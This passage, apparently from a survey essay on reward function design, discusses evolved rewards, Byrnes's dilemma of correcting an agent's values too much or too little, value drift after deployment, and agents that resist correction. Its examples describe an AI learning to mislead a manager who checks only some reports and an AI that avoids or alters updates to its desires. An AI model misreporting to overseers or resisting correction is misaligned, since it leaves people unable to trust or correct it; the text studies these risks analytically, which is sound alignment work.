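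Singh and colleagues conclude that such rewards compensate for an agent's limitations. They cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world would do best to value only its number of descendants. If so, the best reward depends on the learner, and designers who improve an agent's world model may need to reconsider its reward. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* predicts that this kind of search will be most useful when environments vary or change over time, or when agents live only briefly.

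These results come from tiny worlds in which the experimenters chose the features a reward could depend on. For example, they supplied "thirsty" as an input. Evolution therefore never had to connect a reward to a concept that the agent would form later, which is the difficulty Turner described for the genome.

Later simulations relax other assumptions. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit reward functions, and births and deaths depend on the agents' age and energy rather than on a central program that selects which agents reproduce. Hallawa, Born and colleagues (2020) use evolution to determine which behaviours are instinctive and which an agent learns. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), agents inherit a table of action values and keep updating their own copy during life. The reward in that simulation can reinforce dividing in two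 even when repeated division harms the population, so an evaluator may be bad for the group even if it trains individuals well.

Engineers have started to evolve reward functions as readable program code. *Habitats* (2026) keeps a population of reward functions written in Python, each paired with the policy it trained, and varies only the reward code. In *R²E* (2026), a language model combines the two best reward functions so far into a new one. The model's instructions require every component of the function to correspond to a clear behaviour, such as approaching a goal or avoiding collisions.

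### Correcting too much or too little

After hardwiring the reward circuits, designers must decide how long those circuits should keep training the learned value function. Byrnes describes this dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). An agent can't do much unless its world model keeps learning, but designers could stop reward from changing the agent's desires.

Suppose an AI agent reports to a manager on a company's projects, and its designers want the reports to be honest. During training, they check every report and give a reward of 1 for an accurate one and −1 for a false one, and the agent's value function learns these numbers. After training, the manager checks only one report in ten. False good news now earns 1 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.8. Accurate bad news annoys the manager and earns 0.2.

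If correction continues, the learned values move towards these averages. The value of false good news can rise only after the agent tries it, but the agent might start with small exaggerations. At a learning rate of 0.1, the expected value of false good news rises from −1 to above 0.2 after eleven tries. Meanwhile, the value of accurate bad news falls towards 0.2, so the agent comes to prefer misleading the manager.

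If the designers stop the correction when training ends, the agent keeps its preference for accurate reports. But every accurate report in training contained only true statements and gave the reader a correct picture. Because these two features always occurred together, each has a weight of 0.5. Suppose that a year later, the agent has to explain a design that is too complicated for the manager to follow. A simplified account would give the manager the right picture but include some false statements, while a literal account would be entirely true but leave the manager with the wrong picture. Each account has one of the two features, so both score 0.5, and the agent can't use its frozen values to tell which is the honest one. If the designers restarted the correction, the agent would learn to favour whichever account pleased the manager.

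Researchers call the first failure specification gaming, because the agent exploits the gap between what the reward measures and what its designers meant. The second is a form of goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes thinks specification gaming is at least easier to reason about in advance, because people can read the reward function and ask what would score highly. The values of an agent that stopped early may depend on the order of its experiences, or even on the random numbers it started with. He considers this minor compared with the problem of stretching a fuzzy concept to cover new kinds of situations.

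Stopping correction after a set time may not work even in familiar situations. This approach depends on the agent learning what its designers meant before it learns the flaws in the signal. Byrnes doubts that "don't mislead people" is simpler to learn than "don't get caught misleading people". Both require the agent to model what a person believes, and the second is more directly connected to the person's annoyance. In the example, the designers caught every false report during training, so the agent may have learned the wrong rule from the start.

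He is more hopeful about stopping correction only in certain situations, and thinks human compassion works this way. He imagines a supernatural being who offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though he would never meet the aliens and nobody would find out. He proposes that innate circuits detect other people by their faces, voices and touch, and train a predictor to recognise when a thought involves someone else. The predictor learns only while another person is present. At other times it keeps working with a learning rate of zero, so concern for absent people doesn't wear away. Lasting empathy seems to need this sort of protection.

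The same protection can preserve mistakes. If just thinking of a spider produces strong fear, that fear can reinforce the prediction that caused it, and seeing thousands of harmless garden spiders may not correct the mistake.

One commenter on the essay suspected that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and that most people behave well because they depend on others and might get caught. Byrnes largely agreed. He uses compassion to show that such a motivation is possible, not that everyone has it.

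### Drift and correction after deployment

What an agent values can change even if its evaluator is frozen, because the evaluator's weights attach to concepts that the world model keeps revising. Suppose a hospital AI gives a fixed weight of 1 to the concept "patient recovering". As its world model learns, it may start to group heavily sedated patients with recovering ones, because both lie quietly with steady heart rates. The weight is still 1, but the AI now assigns value to sedation. Byrnes compares a motivation system attached to changing concepts to a foundation of shifting sand. Designers could freeze the world model too, but then the agent would stop learning.

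According to Millidge, one advantage of learned evaluators is that people can correct them with new data after deployment. If an evaluator confused sedated patients with recovering ones, nurses could label a few hundred sedated patients, and further training would teach it to tell the two groups apart. A fixed function with the same flaw would keep making the mistake until someone rewrote it. But correcting a learned evaluator requires someone to notice the error and label the data correctly, and a later update could undo the repair.

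In a doctoral thesis, Pedersen evolved a network that supplies a learning agent's reward signal. The agent maintained its performance in new circumstances by continuing to learn from this signal, which favours continued correction when the signal is reliable. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, studies settings where a fixed reward limits how well agents adapt, and lets the rewards keep changing. This makes agents more flexible but removes the fixed standard against which designers could measure drift.

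Values can also drift across a population of agents that have each stopped learning. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an AI that exists in many copies, where human rewards decide which copies persist. In each situation a copy either pursues its task or follows a competing objective. Suppose people reward the task action with probability p, all copies face the same conditions at once, and those that choose wrongly leave no successors. If each copy takes the task action with probability f, the long-run growth of the lineage is, apart from a constant,

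p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

A lineage grows fastest when f, the fraction of the time it takes the task action, equals p, the fraction of the time people reward that action. If people reward the task action 80% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage takes it 80% of the time, and a lineage that always takes it dies out the first time people reward the alternative. So a developer who freezes every copy's values but keeps the copies that users like is still correcting the values from one generation to the next.

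### Agents that resist correction

Correction after deployment may fail if the agent is capable enough to prevent it. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. It could also change its own learning rate, or build a successor with different code for updating desires.

An agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to resist changes to its values, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that made them love only paperclips. This resistance could protect an AI's good early values from a flawed reward, or protect bad values from its designers' corrections. Millidge's remedy is therefore least dependable for an agent that is both very capable and wrong about something important.

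Byrnes thinks resistance is a strong default but not certain, because people often welcome changes in their desires as they grow older. One commenter replied that ordinary people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The commenter also noted that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had unexpected difficulty finding a stable kind of motivation that would leave an AI open to correction.

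The same commenter argued that an agent would try to preserve only some of its preferences. Someone who walks through a smelly passage on the way to work dislikes the smell but would happily wear a mask that blocked it. If an AI disliked misleading people only in the moment, as the commuter dislikes the smell, it would have no reason to keep the dislike and might make long-term plans to get around it. So the values that designers most want to last could be the easiest for the agent to remove.

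A comment on *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* points to proposals for goals that would keep an AI useful while letting people shut it down. These proposals need an agent that actually optimises its reward, so they would be hard to combine with stopping correction early.

### Reward function design or learned human concepts

Byrnes wants a research field devoted to reward functions. A reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has a huge effect. If a programmer reverses the sign of the reward for winning at Othello, the same algorithm becomes expert at losing. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximise it. He thinks neuroscientists who draw on AI have a similar imbalance, focusing on how reward trains the brain and giving little attention to how the hypothalamus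 and brainstem compute it. He counts LeCun's fixed cost module among the better attempts, because LeCun at least made a proposal.

His own starting point is the human reward function, because it sometimes produces compassion and respect for norms. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses three ways this could go wrong. The AI might care about the wrong set of beings. Human honesty and helpfulness may depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a superintelligence. And an AI's long-range goals might eventually crowd out its virtues.

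In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose a related project to infer the brain's reward functions using neural network models, observed behaviour and comparisons between species. They warn against copying the brain wholesale, because humans also wage war and favour their own groups.

The main alternative is to use concepts that an AI has already learned. In *Plan for mediocre alignment*, Byrnes suggested finding the concept "human flourishing" in an AI's world model and directly giving it a very high value, which would avoid having to define flourishing in code. John Wentworth had made a similar proposal in 2022. One difficulty is knowing what the chosen pattern of activity represents, since it might stand for a person saying the words "human flourishing" rather than flourishing itself.

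Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about this plan. He argues that people judge whether a strange future counts as flourishing by consulting their own innate reactions, so the concept seems to extend reliably to new cases. An AI without those reactions would have only its learned associations.

A commenter on his 2025 essay disagreed, arguing that language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, drawing on human writing and on training with a written constitution. The commenter thought much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning. For most of history, people lived beside slaves without objecting, so innate compassion was evidently not enough. The commenter would rather trust a ruler with Claude Opus's morality than a randomly chosen human.

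Byrnes answered that people absorb culture, particularly from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to, and that moral movements draw on feelings such as compassion and indignation. He thinks today's language models behave acceptably mainly because they imitate human data, and he expects that influence to weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning. He also said he might have been thinking about the extension of concepts in the wrong way.

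Hardwired and learned approaches already overlap in practice. As a commenter on a proposal for a new field pointed out, some developers write down principles and have one language model interpret them to produce the reward that trains another. The principles can stay fixed for years, but the reward also depends on how the interpreting model has learned to understand them.
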